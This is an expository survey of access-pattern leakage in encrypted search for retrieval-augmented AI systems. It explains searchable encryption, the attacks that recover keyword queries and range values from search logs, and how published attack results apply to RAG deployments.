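# Access-Pattern Leakage from Encrypted Search in Retrieval-Augmented AI Systems

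## How encrypted search serves a language model, and what the server still sees

Access-pattern leakage is the information that an encrypted search reveals through which records it touches or returns, rather than through their contents. An organisation can encrypt a document collection, store it on a rented server and search it there without handing over the key. The server's operator cannot read the documents but can log which ones each search returns. With some outside knowledge, the operator can sometimes use that log to work out what a document or a search was about. Cryptographers have known of this weakness since the 2000s and have mostly accepted it to keep searches fast.

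The problem now also arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question from passages that a search has just fetched from a document collection, the corpus. The corpus is often confidential (clinical notes, contracts, private messages) and often stored on someone else's machines. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Alibaba Cloud all offer services that connect a customer's documents to a model.

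### One question, from the files to the answer

In an invented example, a law firm wants a model to answer questions about its settlement files, and a partner asks on what terms the firm has settled claims over faulty Halden valves since 2023. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the work behind such an answer into indexing, retrieval and generation.

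Software indexes the files before anyone asks a question. It cleans them, cuts them into short passages and runs each passage through an embedding model. The model turns the passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings. A database stores the embeddings alongside the passages.

For retrieval, the system embeds the partner's question in the same way and looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which for a question embedding q and a passage embedding p is

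cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

where q · p multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bars denote the lengths of the vectors. A top-k search returns the k passages with the highest scores. Software then pastes those passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six stages, whereas Bodea and colleagues use three. The finer division distinguishes the step where the chosen passages are assembled into a prompt that the model can read. This step matters for confidentiality because, in an ordinary system, any encryption protecting the passages must be removed by then. Cryptographic methods can run the model itself on protected input, but they are a separate line of work with their own drawbacks.

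Comparing the question with every stored passage is fine for a small corpus. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) counts about 770 million multiplications per question for a million passages with embeddings of 768 numbers, and larger systems usually use an approximate index instead. A common choice is HNSW ("hierarchical navigable small world"), which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours in a graph with several layers. The top layer holds only a few embeddings and the bottom layer holds them all. A search starts at a fixed point in the top layer, moves to the neighbour closest to the question, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer. It then drops a layer and continues from the same embedding. In the bottom layer it keeps a running list of candidates and returns the best k. The number of steps typically grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size, but the search sometimes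 misses a passage it should have found. Its recall is the share of the true nearest passages that it finds.

### Words, ranges and meanings

Vector search matches by meaning, so it will find the partner a passage about "defective pressure regulators" even though the passage shares no word with "faulty valves". It is much less reliable for the name Halden, which an embedding model may well place close to every other valve maker. For names, case numbers and product codes, a system can add a keyword search, which returns the records that contain an exact term. The condition "since 2023" calls for a range search, which returns every record whose date, amount or other ordered value lies between two bounds. A single question can trigger all three searches, with the keyword and the date limiting which records the vector search covers.

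Each kind of search has encrypted versions, but some are more mature than others. MongoDB's documentation lists encrypted equality and range queries on its database as ready for production, while prefix, suffix and substring searches were still in public preview in version 8.2. Encrypted vector search is newer, but *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have already extended it to searches with a range filter, in a scheme that explicitly allows the server to see the identifiers of the final results.

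### Searching without the key

A server cannot search documents under ordinary encryption because they look like random data. Searchable encryption adds a protected index that lets the server find matching records without the key. The usual description comes from *Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (Curtmola, Garay and colleagues, 2006). At setup, the user generates a secret key, builds the index and uploads it with the encrypted documents. To search for a word, the user computes a search token (called a "trapdoor" in the paper) from the key and the word, and sends only the token. The server uses the token and the index to get a list of identifiers for the documents that contain the word.

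In SSE-1, the first of their two schemes, the user lists the documents that contain each word and splits each list into single entries. The user encrypts each entry under its own key and puts the entries from all the lists into one large array in scrambled order. Each entry also holds the position and key of the next entry in its list. A second table gives the position and key of the first entry for each word, hidden by a mask that only the holder of the secret key can compute.

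Before any search, the server cannot tell how long a list is. A token for "Halden" lets the server find the right row of the second table and remove its mask. The server then follows the chain through the array, reading one document identifier after another. It still cannot follow the chains for other words, and the documents themselves stay encrypted. But the server now knows which documents matched, because it had to find them to answer the search.

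Curtmola and colleagues acknowledged that they let the server see the results of a search so that it would take only one round of communication. Oblivious RAM, a storage protocol that moves the data after every access, could already hide everything, but its better-performing version needed more rounds per read as the collection grew.

Tokens of this kind do not work for embeddings, because two wordings of the same question produce slightly different lists of numbers. Encrypting the text but not the embeddings would also be pointless. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered the original text from embeddings with high fidelity. Even without recovering the text, the server could tell from the distances between stored embeddings which files cover similar topics, before anyone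 had asked a question.

One answer is distance-comparison-preserving encryption. The client multiplies every embedding by a secret factor and shifts the result by a small random amount. The shift is small enough that clear differences in distance survive. If x, y and z are embeddings, x′, y′ and z′ are their encrypted forms and β is a fixed margin, then

‖x − y‖ < ‖x − z‖ − β  implies  ‖x′ − y′‖ < ‖x′ − z′‖.

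So if one passage is closer to the question than another by more than β, it is still closer after encryption, and the server can rank passages without being able to read them. Other designs use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or divide the data between two servers. The designs differ in what the server learns while producing a result.

### The leakage profile

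Nearly all of this literature assumes a curious server (also called "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest"), which runs the search correctly but records and analyses everything it sees. It does not tamper with results or add searches of its own. This assumption fits a cloud company with a reputation to keep, or an employee there with access to the logs, but not an intruder who alters data.

A scheme's leakage profile lists exactly what its security proof allows the server to learn. For SSE-1, the list is short: the number of documents, the total size of the encrypted collection, which documents each search returns, and which searches repeat an earlier one. Schemes that allow changes to the collection have longer profiles. The profile in *Dynamic Local Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (2022) has separate parts for setup, searches and updates. *S-Leak* (2025) describes how a search that combines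 several keywords can leak facts about an individual keyword, in addition to what the query as a whole reveals.

Systems built for RAG differ just as much in what the server sees. In the design of Li and colleagues, the server may see which groups of records a search enters and which path it takes through the HNSW graph, though the client adds decoy traffic to obscure this. In Hua and Xiao's design, two servers see a coarse set of candidates for each question, with a median size between 382 and 1,952 documents depending on the corpus. The client picks the final few from that set and fetches them through private information retrieval, a protocol that hides from the server which item was fetched.

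Three patterns appear in most profiles. The table shows all three in a log that a server might hold after five searches over five of the law firm's records. Searches 1 to 3 are keyword searches, and searches 4 and 5 are top-k vector searches with k = 3.

| Encrypted record | Search 1 (token 5c) | Search 2 (token 90) | Search 3 (token 5c) | Search 4 (vector e1) | Search 5 (vector 7b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
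| A, 2 KB | returned | – | returned | returned | returned |
| B, 1 KB | – | – | – | – | – |
| C, 2 KB | – | – | – | returned | returned |
| D, 4 KB | returned | returned | returned | returned | returned |
| E, 1 KB | returned | – | returned | – | – |
| Records returned | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data returned | 7 KB | 4 KB | 7 KB | 8 KB | 8 KB |

The access pattern is the record of which items each search returned, for example {A, D, E}, then {D}, then {A, D, E} again, then {A, C, D} twice. More broadly, it also includes the storage locations that a search accesses before it has a result, such as the nodes visited in an HNSW graph. Zhang and colleagues inspected the responses of Quiver, an open-source vector database that searches encrypted embeddings, and found long random-looking identifiers that stayed the same from one search to the next. Even if identifiers are meaningless, their stability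 is enough for a server to detect that A and D were returned together in four of the five searches in the example above. Three better-known databases, Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate, also return identifiers through their client interfaces, but Zhang and colleagues did not examine what those servers can observe when the data are encrypted.

The search pattern reveals to the server which searches repeat an earlier one, and therefore how often each is made. Searches 1 and 3 carry the same token, so both were for the same word. Oya and Kerschbaum (2020), in *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough*, call this explicit leakage and contrast it with implicit leakage. If the client randomised its tokens, searches 1 and 3 would look unrelated, but both would still return A, D and E, and the server could match them by their results.

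In vector search, matching results don't prove that a question was repeated. Suppose search 4 was the partner's question and search 5 was a colleague's rewording of it. The questions and their encrypted vectors differ, but both searches retrieved the same three passages. The server's operator can infer only that the two questions were probably about much the same matter, though that may be all the operator wanted to know.

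The volume pattern is how many records, or how much data, each search returns. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Forward and Backward Private Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (2023) treats the number of matching files and the size of each file as two separate leaks, a distinction that is useful for RAG. A keyword search returns every record that contains the word, so the server can learn something about the word from the count. A top-k search always returns k records, so the server learns nothing about the question from the count, but the sizes can still vary unless the owner cuts or pads all passages to the same length.

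A RAG system can leak all this at two points, when it searches the embeddings and when it fetches the matching passages. If a design hides the search but then requests passages A, C and D by name, the server still logs the same row.

### What a security proof leaves open

Designers of searchable encryption do prove their schemes secure, and the proofs are sound as far as they go. Curtmola and colleagues set the pattern. They call the documents and the searched words together a history, everything that reaches the server its view, and the facts that the scheme is allowed to leak its trace. A scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can tell apart the views of two histories that have the same trace, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. An equivalent definition uses a simulator, a program that never gets to see the documents or the searches. With D for the corpus, q₁ to q_M for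 the searches and L for the leakage profile, the requirement is

View(D, q₁, …, q_M) ≈ Simulator(L(D, q₁, …, q_M)).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides. If a program that knows only the leakage can forge a convincing transcript, the real transcript reveals nothing useful beyond the leakage. The stronger, adaptive form of the definition lets the adversary choose each search after seeing the outcome of earlier ones. A RAG system needs this form because people ask follow-up questions. Hua and Xiao prove security for adaptive queries.

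The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on L, and the definition puts no limit on what L may contain. A scheme that published every document in full would pass if its profile listed "every document in full". The guarantee is only that the server cannot tell which of the histories with the same trace is the true one. It does not ensure that many of them are plausible, so the firm can lose privacy even when the encryption and the proof both hold. If a thousand quite different law firms could have produced the log in the table, the firm has lost little. But if the operator has read in the press that a single dispute took up most of this firm's year, the obvious guess is that record D, the longest of the five and a match for every search, concerns that dispute.

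The harm comes from combining the leakage with auxiliary knowledge, which is information the server has from other sources, such as similar documents, category statistics or the contents of a few records. Zhang and colleagues show this for vector search. The server can use access patterns to sort records into groups, but it can't name the groups from the log alone, because the log would be identical if the hidden names of two categories were swapped. Cryptographers call an inference that combines permitted leakage with outside knowledge a leakage-abuse attack. *Practical Passive Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Symmetric Searchable Encryption* (Giraud, Anzala-Yamajako and colleagues, 2017) observes that it is hard to determine how much anyone can infer in practice from a given leakage profile. In effect, researchers find out by building attacks and measuring how well they work. A failed attack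 is weak reassurance, since the next one may use the leakage better or start from better outside knowledge.

### Four arrangements

Whether this leakage matters to a particular RAG system depends on where the data and the model are hosted. Papers assume different arrangements, sometimes with little comment, and a defence that is essential in one arrangement can be pointless in another.

Access patterns matter most when the owner outsources the storage and keeps the model. Ye and colleagues describe this arrangement in three phases. The user first embeds and encrypts files locally and uploads both the encrypted text and the encrypted embeddings. To ask a question, the user sends the cloud an encrypted embedding of it, and the cloud returns the k closest encrypted files. The user then decrypts the files and passes them to the model with the question. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026)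 examines a variant for companies, in which a trusted server holds the keys and computes the embeddings, and only the vector database is untrusted. The secrets here are the corpus, the questions, and the sequence of questions over time, which in the law firm's case would show which matters are active. The storage provider never holds a readable passage, so its best evidence is its log, and how much the log reveals depends on the leakage profile.

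In Li and colleagues' design, the client uses OpenAI's embedding model and then passes decrypted passages to a language model. If either model runs as a hosted service, the company running it receives plain text, no matter how little the storage provider can see.

In the second arrangement, one provider both stores the corpus and runs the model. It may encrypt the documents on disk and in transit, but Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that while the model runs, the prompt ordinarily sits unencrypted in memory, where the operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it. In a RAG system, the prompt contains the question and the retrieved passages, so a provider that can read it learns little more from knowing which records the passages came from. Only the part of the corpus that no question has yet retrieved stays hidden,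 and that part shrinks with use. An owner worried about this provider gains almost nothing from hiding access patterns unless something also hides the prompt.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is one way to conceal it. A TEE is a hardware-protected part of a server, with encrypted and isolated memory, designed to keep the server's operator from reading its contents. Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering its models inside TEEs in September 2026, and that the protection covers both the processor and the graphics chips. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see a customer's data there.

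In the third arrangement, the search runs inside protected hardware (a TEE), while the index is stored outside it to save money. *ONYX* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an index of 20 million embeddings of 3 KB each, which needs 64 GB of memory if it is kept entirely inside the TEE, but about 2 GB if most of it is stored on the host's ordinary solid-state drive. Each time the search reads from the drive, the host can see which block it reads. The blocks are encrypted, but the sequence of reads forms an access pattern. The secrets at stake are the same as when the owner keeps the model, the corpus and the questions, but the log is more detailed because it records the steps of the search as well as its outcome.

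Rathee and colleagues assume that the processor works as intended and that the code inside the TEE has no exploitable flaws. They exclude attacks through caches, page faults, timing or physical tampering, as well as the pattern of accesses to main memory. The language model needs protection too, because if the passages leave the TEE for an unprotected model run by the same company, that company can read the prompt.

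In the fourth arrangement, the provider owns the corpus, or may read it anyway, and only the question is secret. Examples are a lawyer searching a commercial database of judgments and a patient consulting a medical library. Li and colleagues place SANNS, Tiptoe and Pacmann here, all of which protect the query and leave the documents in plain text. RemoteRAG, which adds noise to the question's embedding before sending it, also belongs here. The provider needs no outside knowledge to interpret an access pattern, because it can read the returned records and see what the question was about. Renaming or re-encrypting records would not protect the lawyer or the patient, who need a search in which the provider cannot tell which records it has returned.

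## Keyword search: what the returned documents reveal

In cryptography, query recovery means working out which word a search token stands for. The recovered words show what people in the organisation are asking about. They also reveal what the corpus contains, because each word the server identifies describes the documents that the search returned.

### How a count can identify a word

Encryption does not change how many documents contain a word, or how many contain both of two words. Let R(t) be the set of records that token t returned, and N the number of records in the corpus. The server can work out

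v(t) = |R(t)| / N  and  c(s, t) = |R(s) ∩ R(t)| / N,

which are the share of records that one search returned and the share that two searches have in common. If the server also has readable documents of a similar kind, it can compute the same shares for actual words. It then looks for the assignment of words to tokens that makes the two sets of numbers agree best.

Suppose the law firm stores 1,000 settlement files, and the server's operator has obtained a similar set from another firm. In that set, 30% of the files contain "injury", 12% contain "insurer" and 12% contain "valve". In the log, token a returned 300 records, and tokens b and c returned 120 each. Token a is probably "injury", but b and c could each be "insurer" or "valve". To distinguish them, the operator can count how many records each shares with a. Token b shares 90 and c shares 20. In the other firm's set, 9% of the files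 contain both "insurer" and "injury", and 2% contain both "valve" and "injury", so b is probably "insurer" and c is probably "valve".

A real vocabulary has thousands of words, so an attacker has far more ways to guess wrong. But the attacker also has more evidence, since a thousand tokens have almost half a million pairwise overlaps.

The number of documents containing a word varies by chance from one collection to the next, which limits what that count can reveal. If a word appears in a share p of documents of some kind, its count in N such documents has a standard deviation of about √(Np(1 − p)). To tell two words apart by their counts, the gap between their typical counts has to be clearly larger than that. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Query Recovery from Easy to Hard* that word counts follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word appears in about 1/n as many documents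 as the most common one. In a collection of 10,000 documents where the most common word appears in 5,000, the fifth word would appear in about 1,000 and the sixth in about 830, a gap of more than five standard deviations. The 100th and 101st words would differ by only half a document, with a standard deviation of about seven.

Nie and colleagues tried to guess words in 30,109 emails from the energy company Enron, the usual test corpus in this field, using only each word's count and how often the user searched for it. They guessed correctly almost 80% of the time for words in the top tenth on both measures, but 10% of the time for words outside the top tenth on both.

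Once the server has matched a token to a word, it knows that every record returned for that token contains the word. In the example, a record returned for a and c but not for b mentions an injury and a valve but not an insurer. The words that are easiest to identify reveal the least about any one record, because many records contain them. Learning that a record contains a word found in 30% of all records gives the server log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits of information. For a word found in one record in a thousand, it is about 10 bits. Common words reveal more in combination, so the server has, in effect, a rough summary of any record that has matched a dozen identified searches.

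### Attacks from 2012 to 2024

Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu published the first attack of this kind in 2012. It used overlaps between the sets of returned documents and appeared to recover about 80% of searches over the Enron emails. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) explains that this figure was misleading because the attacker's outside knowledge came from documents that were not independent of those under attack, and the test covered only 2,500 of some 77,000 keywords. When Cash, Grubbs, Perry and Ristenpart repeated the attack in 2015 with independent documents, it recovered nothing. It worked reasonably well only if the server already knew at least 95% of the client's documents.

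Cash and colleagues then built an attack that also uses counts. A server operator who knows most of the corpus can rule out every word whose count does not fit a token, and can use overlaps with already identified tokens to rule out more. *A Highly Accurate Query-Recovery Attack against Searchable Encryption using Non-Indexed Documents* (Damie, Hahn and Peter, 2023) quotes a direct comparison of the two attacks from the 2015 paper. With 500 keywords and 95% of the documents known, the older attack recovered about 30% of searches and the newer one 70%.

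Later attacks did without the client's own documents. The one in *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* gives the server a separate set of emails from the same source, along with slightly outdated figures on how often people search for each word. It treats counts and search frequencies as independent evidence and chooses the assignment w that maximises

Σₜ [ log P(count of t | w(t)) + log P(frequency of t | w(t)) ].

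With 1,000 keywords from the Enron emails, an attack using either kind of evidence alone recovered less than 15% of searches, while an attack combining them recovered more than twice as many as either one alone. After about 250 searches, some of them repeats, the combined attack recovered 74% with a vocabulary of 100 keywords, 48% with 500, 37% with 1,000 and 22% with 3,000.

Damie and colleagues returned to overlaps in a paper that first appeared in 2021. Their attack starts from a few searches whose words the server already knows. It looks at how every other token overlaps with these known searches, and finds the word with the most similar pattern in the outside documents. It then adds its most certain guesses to the known searches and repeats the process. With 1,000 keywords from the Enron emails and 150 observed searches, the attack recovered about 85% of the other searches from ten known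 ones. It recovered 62% from five, though results varied a lot between runs. The attack also scores its confidence in each guess, which makes it more useful than the percentage alone suggests, because the attacker can tell which guesses are more likely to be right.

The *IHOP* attack (Oya and Kerschbaum, 2021) requires neither known documents nor known searches. It can combine counts, overlaps and frequencies, and it improves the whole assignment of keywords to tokens over many rounds. On a mailing list of the Lucene software project, with 1,000 keywords, it identified about 99% of tokens in 15 minutes, whereas an earlier method based on overlaps took almost three days to reach 56%. Those tokens came from schemes that reveal which records match each token as soon as the client uploads the index. The recovery rate was lower under schemes such as SSE-1, which reveal matches only for searched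 words. Giraud and colleagues built passive attacks on three leakage profiles of the first, leakier kind that vendors had deployed in commercial cloud products.

The Jigsaw attack by Nie and colleagues exploits the difference between common and rare words. It identifies the most distinctive tokens first, discards guesses that do not fit the overlaps, and uses the remaining guesses to identify other tokens. It recovered over 95% of searches on the Enron emails, and over 98% on the Lucene list and on a million Wikipedia articles. Without any search frequencies, it still recovered more than 90%. Using frequencies that were 150 weeks old instead of ten lowered accuracy on the Enron emails only from 93% to 88%.

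The table sets out the conditions behind the main results, all for schemes without padding or other defences.

| Attack | Corpus | Keywords | What the server had | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, as retested in 2015 | Enron | 500 | 95% of the documents, 8 known searches | about 30% |
| Cash and colleagues | Enron | 500 | 95% of the documents, 8 known searches | about 70% |
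| *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* | Lucene | 1,000 | the other half of the emails, web search trends | 37% |
| Damie and colleagues | Enron, 18,000 emails | 1,000 | 12,000 other emails, 10 known searches | about 85% |
| Oya and Kerschbaum | Lucene, 20,000 emails | 1,000 | 10,000 other emails | about 99% |
| Nie and colleagues | Enron, half of 30,109 emails | 1,000 | the other half of the emails, web search trends | over 95% |

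The figures in the last column are less comparable than they look because the papers count repeated searches differently. Damie and colleagues count each distinct search once, as do Oya and Kerschbaum in *IHOP*, but Nie and colleagues count every repetition, which favours an attack that does best on popular searches. In the first stage of Jigsaw on the Enron emails, for example, about 58 of 100 guesses were correct on average, but the accuracy was 77% because the correct guesses included the most frequent searches.

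All these attacks assume a fixed corpus, but a RAG corpus usually grows. Newer schemes for changing collections offer forward privacy, which stops the server from linking a new document to past searches, and backward privacy, which stops later searches from reaching deleted documents. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Forward and Backward Private Searchable Symmetric Encryption* found that changes over time can help an attacker. In most of these schemes the server can still tell which searches are for the same word, and each word's popularity changes differently over time. An attack based on popularity recovered 1.8% of searches with search statistics for a single period, and between 63.5% and 93.4% with statistics for 24 periods, depending on the setting. A second attack, which used the number and size of matching files, recovered up to 36.8% when the server knew half of the added files and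 the client had deleted up to 30% of the collection.

### Several keywords, and evidence from the operating system

People rarely search for one word at a time. Searches that require several words together are harder to attack because there are far more candidates. A vocabulary of 4,000 words has about 8 million pairs and 10.7 billion triples. These searches also return fewer records, so their counts are less distinctive. *Passive Query-Recovery Attack Against Secure Conjunctive Keyword Search Schemes* (2023) adapted the method of Damie and colleagues to such searches, partly because it was fast enough to handle so many combinations.

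*S-Leak* avoids this problem by exploiting a shortcut in the search schemes. To save work, most of the efficient schemes look up the rarest word of a combination first and then check which of the documents containing it also contain the other words. This reveals to the server how many documents match the rarest word and which searches share it. The attack identifies the rarest word and then considers only the words that people plausibly combine with it. In a test with 161,700 possible combinations, it identified at least one keyword in 95.15% of searches, at least two in 82.57% and all three in 58%.

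These rates are high, but a vocabulary of just 100 words yields 161,700 triples. The attack also assumes that the server knows roughly how often people search for particular words and pairs of words. Even so, an attacker may need only partial recovery. If the server learns that a partner searched for "valve" and "settlement" together with some third word, the third word may hardly matter.

A cloud provider controls the machine as well as the search software, so it can also record which files the machine opens during a search. Dimobi (2026) tested this in *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring*, using a monitoring facility built into Linux. An attack that used only result counts identified 77.8% of searches, and one that also used the record of opened files identified all of them. Several searches had each returned 12 emails but had opened different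 files.

The conditions were almost as favourable to the attacker as possible. The corpus was 100 Enron emails, the encryption left the filenames unchanged, and the attacker knew which keywords appeared in which file. The monitoring in effect supplied the access pattern, which most of the attacks above assume the attacker already has. Dimobi's finding matters more for a design that hides the search results from the search software but not from the machine that opens the files.

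### Would a real server know enough?

Blackstone and colleagues doubt that a server would know enough of the documents to carry out the attacks, at least those of 2012 and 2015. By their account, the original 2015 attack recovered 40% of searches when the server knew 80% of the documents, and none when it knew 75%. They could think of few ways for a server to obtain that many documents. The client might have encrypted documents that were once public, or kept local copies that later leaked, though a client with local copies of three quarters of the collection would have little need to search it in the cloud.

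They then weakened their own case by designing an attack that works when the server knows far fewer of the documents. When the server knew 5% of them, this attack recovered about 70% of searches over ten Enron mailboxes. A server could plausibly know 5% of some organisations' documents. A law firm's files, for example, contain court filings, and letters that the other side also holds. In a corpus of a million documents, though, 5% is still 50,000 documents. The test also used only searches for the 500 most common of 115,679 keywords.

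Zhang, Katz and Papamanthou showed in 2016 that a server learns more if it can add documents to the corpus than if it only observes. *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* gives the example of a system that indexes incoming email, where anyone who can send a message can add a document.

The later attacks avoid Blackstone and colleagues' objection about known documents, since they need only similar ones. But in the tests, "similar" has usually meant the other part of the same collection, after a random split. Such documents come from the same people, writing about the same business in the same years. Damie and colleagues measured how much this matters. They define the distance between two collections as

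ε = ‖C₁ − C₂‖,

where C₁ and C₂ are tables of the share of documents in which each pair of keywords appears together. They give 0.8 as an example of a small enough distance for their attack. Between the Enron emails and the Lucene mailing list, the distance was 10.2. With one as outside knowledge and the other as the target, the attack never recovered more than five searches in 50 runs. Part of the reason is that the two collections had only 56% of their keywords in common, and an attack cannot recover a word that is missing from its own list.

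So public text of roughly the right genre may be of little use to an attacker, but material from inside the organisation is dangerous. Damie and colleagues cite a colleague's mailbox and documents from an earlier breach as examples. Deleting the breached documents from the corpus would not help much, because they would still resemble the ones that remain. Accuracy also depends on how much material the attacker has. When Damie and colleagues halved the attacker's 12,000 emails, average accuracy fell to 68%.

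An attack's success depends as much on which words people search for as on what the server already knows. Blackstone and colleagues tested the 2012 and 2015 attacks on words that appeared in fewer than 20 documents. Neither attack recovered any searches, even when the server knew the entire corpus. Their own attack, with the same knowledge, recovered about 20% of searches for words that appeared in only one document. They suspect that people mostly search for rarer words, because searches for common words return too many documents to be useful.

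Damie and colleagues worry that many tests make the schemes look safer than they are, because the tests choose search words at random from the vocabulary, while people may favour common words. With a vocabulary of 4,000 words, their attack recovered 81% of searches when common words dominated, nearly twice the rate for words chosen at random. The attack was ineffective when rare words dominated.

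Logs of real searches over these collections would help settle the matter, but *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* reports finding no public logs for either the Enron or the Lucene emails. Its simulated searches follow Google Trends, which shows how popular a word is in web searches. Nie and colleagues did the same for the two email collections and used page views for Wikipedia. Such data are a reasonable stand-in for how interest in a word changes over time, but weak evidence about what an employee looks for in a company archive.

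Damie and colleagues think that nobody should use searchable encryption without further defences, while Blackstone and colleagues think that existing schemes are good enough for some uses. The evidence suggests that the danger is serious for common words when the server has documents from the same organisation, and much smaller for rare words or when the server has only text from elsewhere. An owner usually cannot check what the server's operator has obtained, so it seems sensible to plan for the worse case.

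### When a model writes the searches

None of these experiments used searches written by a language model, so their recovery rates may not hold for RAG. The rates for RAG could plausibly be higher or lower.

A RAG system can produce searches much faster than one person searching a mailbox. The 250 searches in *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* represent five a week for 50 weeks. An office where 50 people each ask five questions a day would send the server that many in one day, even if each question triggered only one keyword search. More searches generally improve attacks that use frequencies.

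A model may also split one question into several searches, or search again after reading the first results, so that each search makes certain others more likely to follow. The closest evidence comes from Oya and Kerschbaum, who simulated a user whose choice of each keyword depended on the one before. They designed the test so that counts and overlaps were useless, and gave the user a defence that made every stored item look equally popular. The attack still recovered about 48% of keywords from the order of the searches with poor outside knowledge of the user's habits, and about 69% with good knowledge. It is an open question whether a model's searches follow such regular patterns.

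The attacker's task is harder because a RAG system needs keyword search mainly for names and codes, most of which are rare. *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* excluded any word that was not in an English dictionary from its tests, so they would not have covered "Halden". Another firm's files may never mention the name, in which case the attacks described here could not produce it.

That protects the name, but the subject of the search may still leak. If the token for "Halden" returns 15 records, and the server has already linked most of them to "valve", "injury" and "settlement", its operator can tell roughly what the search was about.

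Record size and the number of records returned would also change the result. The email experiments index whole messages, whereas a RAG system usually indexes short passages, in which two given words appear together less often. If the system requests only the few best matches for a keyword, the server learns as little from the number of matches as it does in a top-k vector search, but it can still see which records are returned by more than one search.

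## Range search: what filters on dates, amounts and other ordered fields reveal

The partner's question about Halden valves included the condition "since 2023", which the system applies with a range search. Each range search returns the records from an unbroken stretch of dates. With enough overlapping results, a server can sort encrypted records that it cannot read, even if it has no similar documents to compare them with.

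### How overlapping results give away the order

Suppose four encrypted records, F, G, H and J, each have a settlement year between 2016 and 2025. The server receives three searches but sees only the last column of this table.

| Search | Years requested (hidden) | Records returned (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016–2019 | F, G |
| 2 | 2018–2021 | G, H |
| 3 | 2020–2025 | H, J |

Search 1 returned F and G but not H or J, so neither H nor J lies between them. By the same reasoning, G and H are neighbours, and so are H and J. Only two orders fit: F, G, H, J and its reverse. An attacker can't tell from the log which is right, because either order could have produced it. Cryptographers call this recovering the order "up to reflection". One outside fact, such as that J is a recent file, is enough to identify the correct order.

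Grubbs, Lacharité and colleagues automated this reasoning in *Learning to Reconstruct* (2019). They used a PQ-tree, a data structure that compactly represents every order still consistent with the results so far. Each new result can rule out some orders. The method works however people choose their ranges, though their choices affect how quickly it rules orders out.

The order alone does not reveal the values or the gaps between them. The server in the example has not learned that F dates from 2017, or that H and J are four years apart while G and H are one year apart. If the field held settlement amounts, the server would know which of the two cases at opposite ends of the order was the largest, but not how much the firm paid.

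The order of the records reveals their values if the data are dense, meaning that every possible value occurs in at least one record. The third group of records in the order must then hold the third value on the scale. If some values are missing, the server needs further evidence about how people search or how the values are distributed.

### Recovering exact values

Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases*, took their further evidence from how people search. They assumed uniform searches, in which every possible range is equally likely. If a field can take N values, there are N(N + 1)/2 ranges, and the kth value lies in k(N + 1 − k) of them. A record with that value therefore appears in a search with probability

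p(k) = 2k(N + 1 − k) / (N(N + 1)).

In the ten-year example, 18 of the 55 ranges include F's year, 28 include G's, 30 include H's and 18 include J's. F and J appear equally often because F is as far from one end of the scale as J is from the other. To tell such records apart, the attacker picks a record at one end of the order and counts how often each of the others appears with it. If that record is F, 14 ranges also include G, but only 4 also include J.

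Kellaris and colleagues proved that about N⁴ log N uniform searches are enough to recover every value, up to reflection, whether or not the data are dense. They also proved that for some databases no method can succeed with far fewer than N⁴. So many searches are needed because the frequencies of neighbouring values can differ by as little as about 1/N². The random error in a measured frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of searches, so detecting a difference that small takes about N⁴ searches. For dense data, where the order of the records is enough to recover their values, they needed only about N² log N.

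They tested the attack on 6,786 databases built from hospital records and recovered every value in all of them, simulating the searches when running them would have taken more than an hour. For a field with 22 age bands, N⁴ is about 234,000. An office that sends 250 range searches a day would reach that number in about two and a half years. For length of stay, with 365 possible values, N⁴ is nearly 18 billion, and the same office would need almost 200,000 years to send that many searches.

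*Improved Reconstruction Attacks on Encrypted Data Using Range Query Leakage* (Lacharité, Minaud and Paterson, 2018) greatly reduced the number of searches needed for dense data, in which each of the N possible values appears in at least one record. The attack groups records that no search has yet separated. Once there are N groups, each must hold exactly one value, and the attack sorts the groups using their overlaps. If every range is equally likely to be searched, this takes at most N(log N + 3) searches on average for N of at least 26, where log is the natural logarithm. For ages from 0 to 124, the paper's tighter bound is about 830 searches, compared with about 75,000 for the earlier attack.

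How often real data are dense depends mainly on how fine the scale is. In one of Kellaris and colleagues' two hospital collections, 85% of hospitals had dense data for mortality risk, which has four levels, but none had dense data for length of stay. A law firm's records are probably dense for settlement year but almost certainly not for exact settlement amount.

### Settling for approximate values

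An attacker may not need exact values; a competitor would gain a lot from knowing every settlement to within 5% of the scale. Grubbs and colleagues showed in 2019 that the number of searches needed for an approximate attack need not depend on N, provided the attacker gives up on records near the two ends. If ε is the permitted error as a share of the scale, about ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) uniform searches are enough. This falls to ε⁻² log(1/ε) if at least one record lies roughly a quarter of the way from either end. In simulations with a million possible values, 500 searches placed almost all records to within 5% of the scale.

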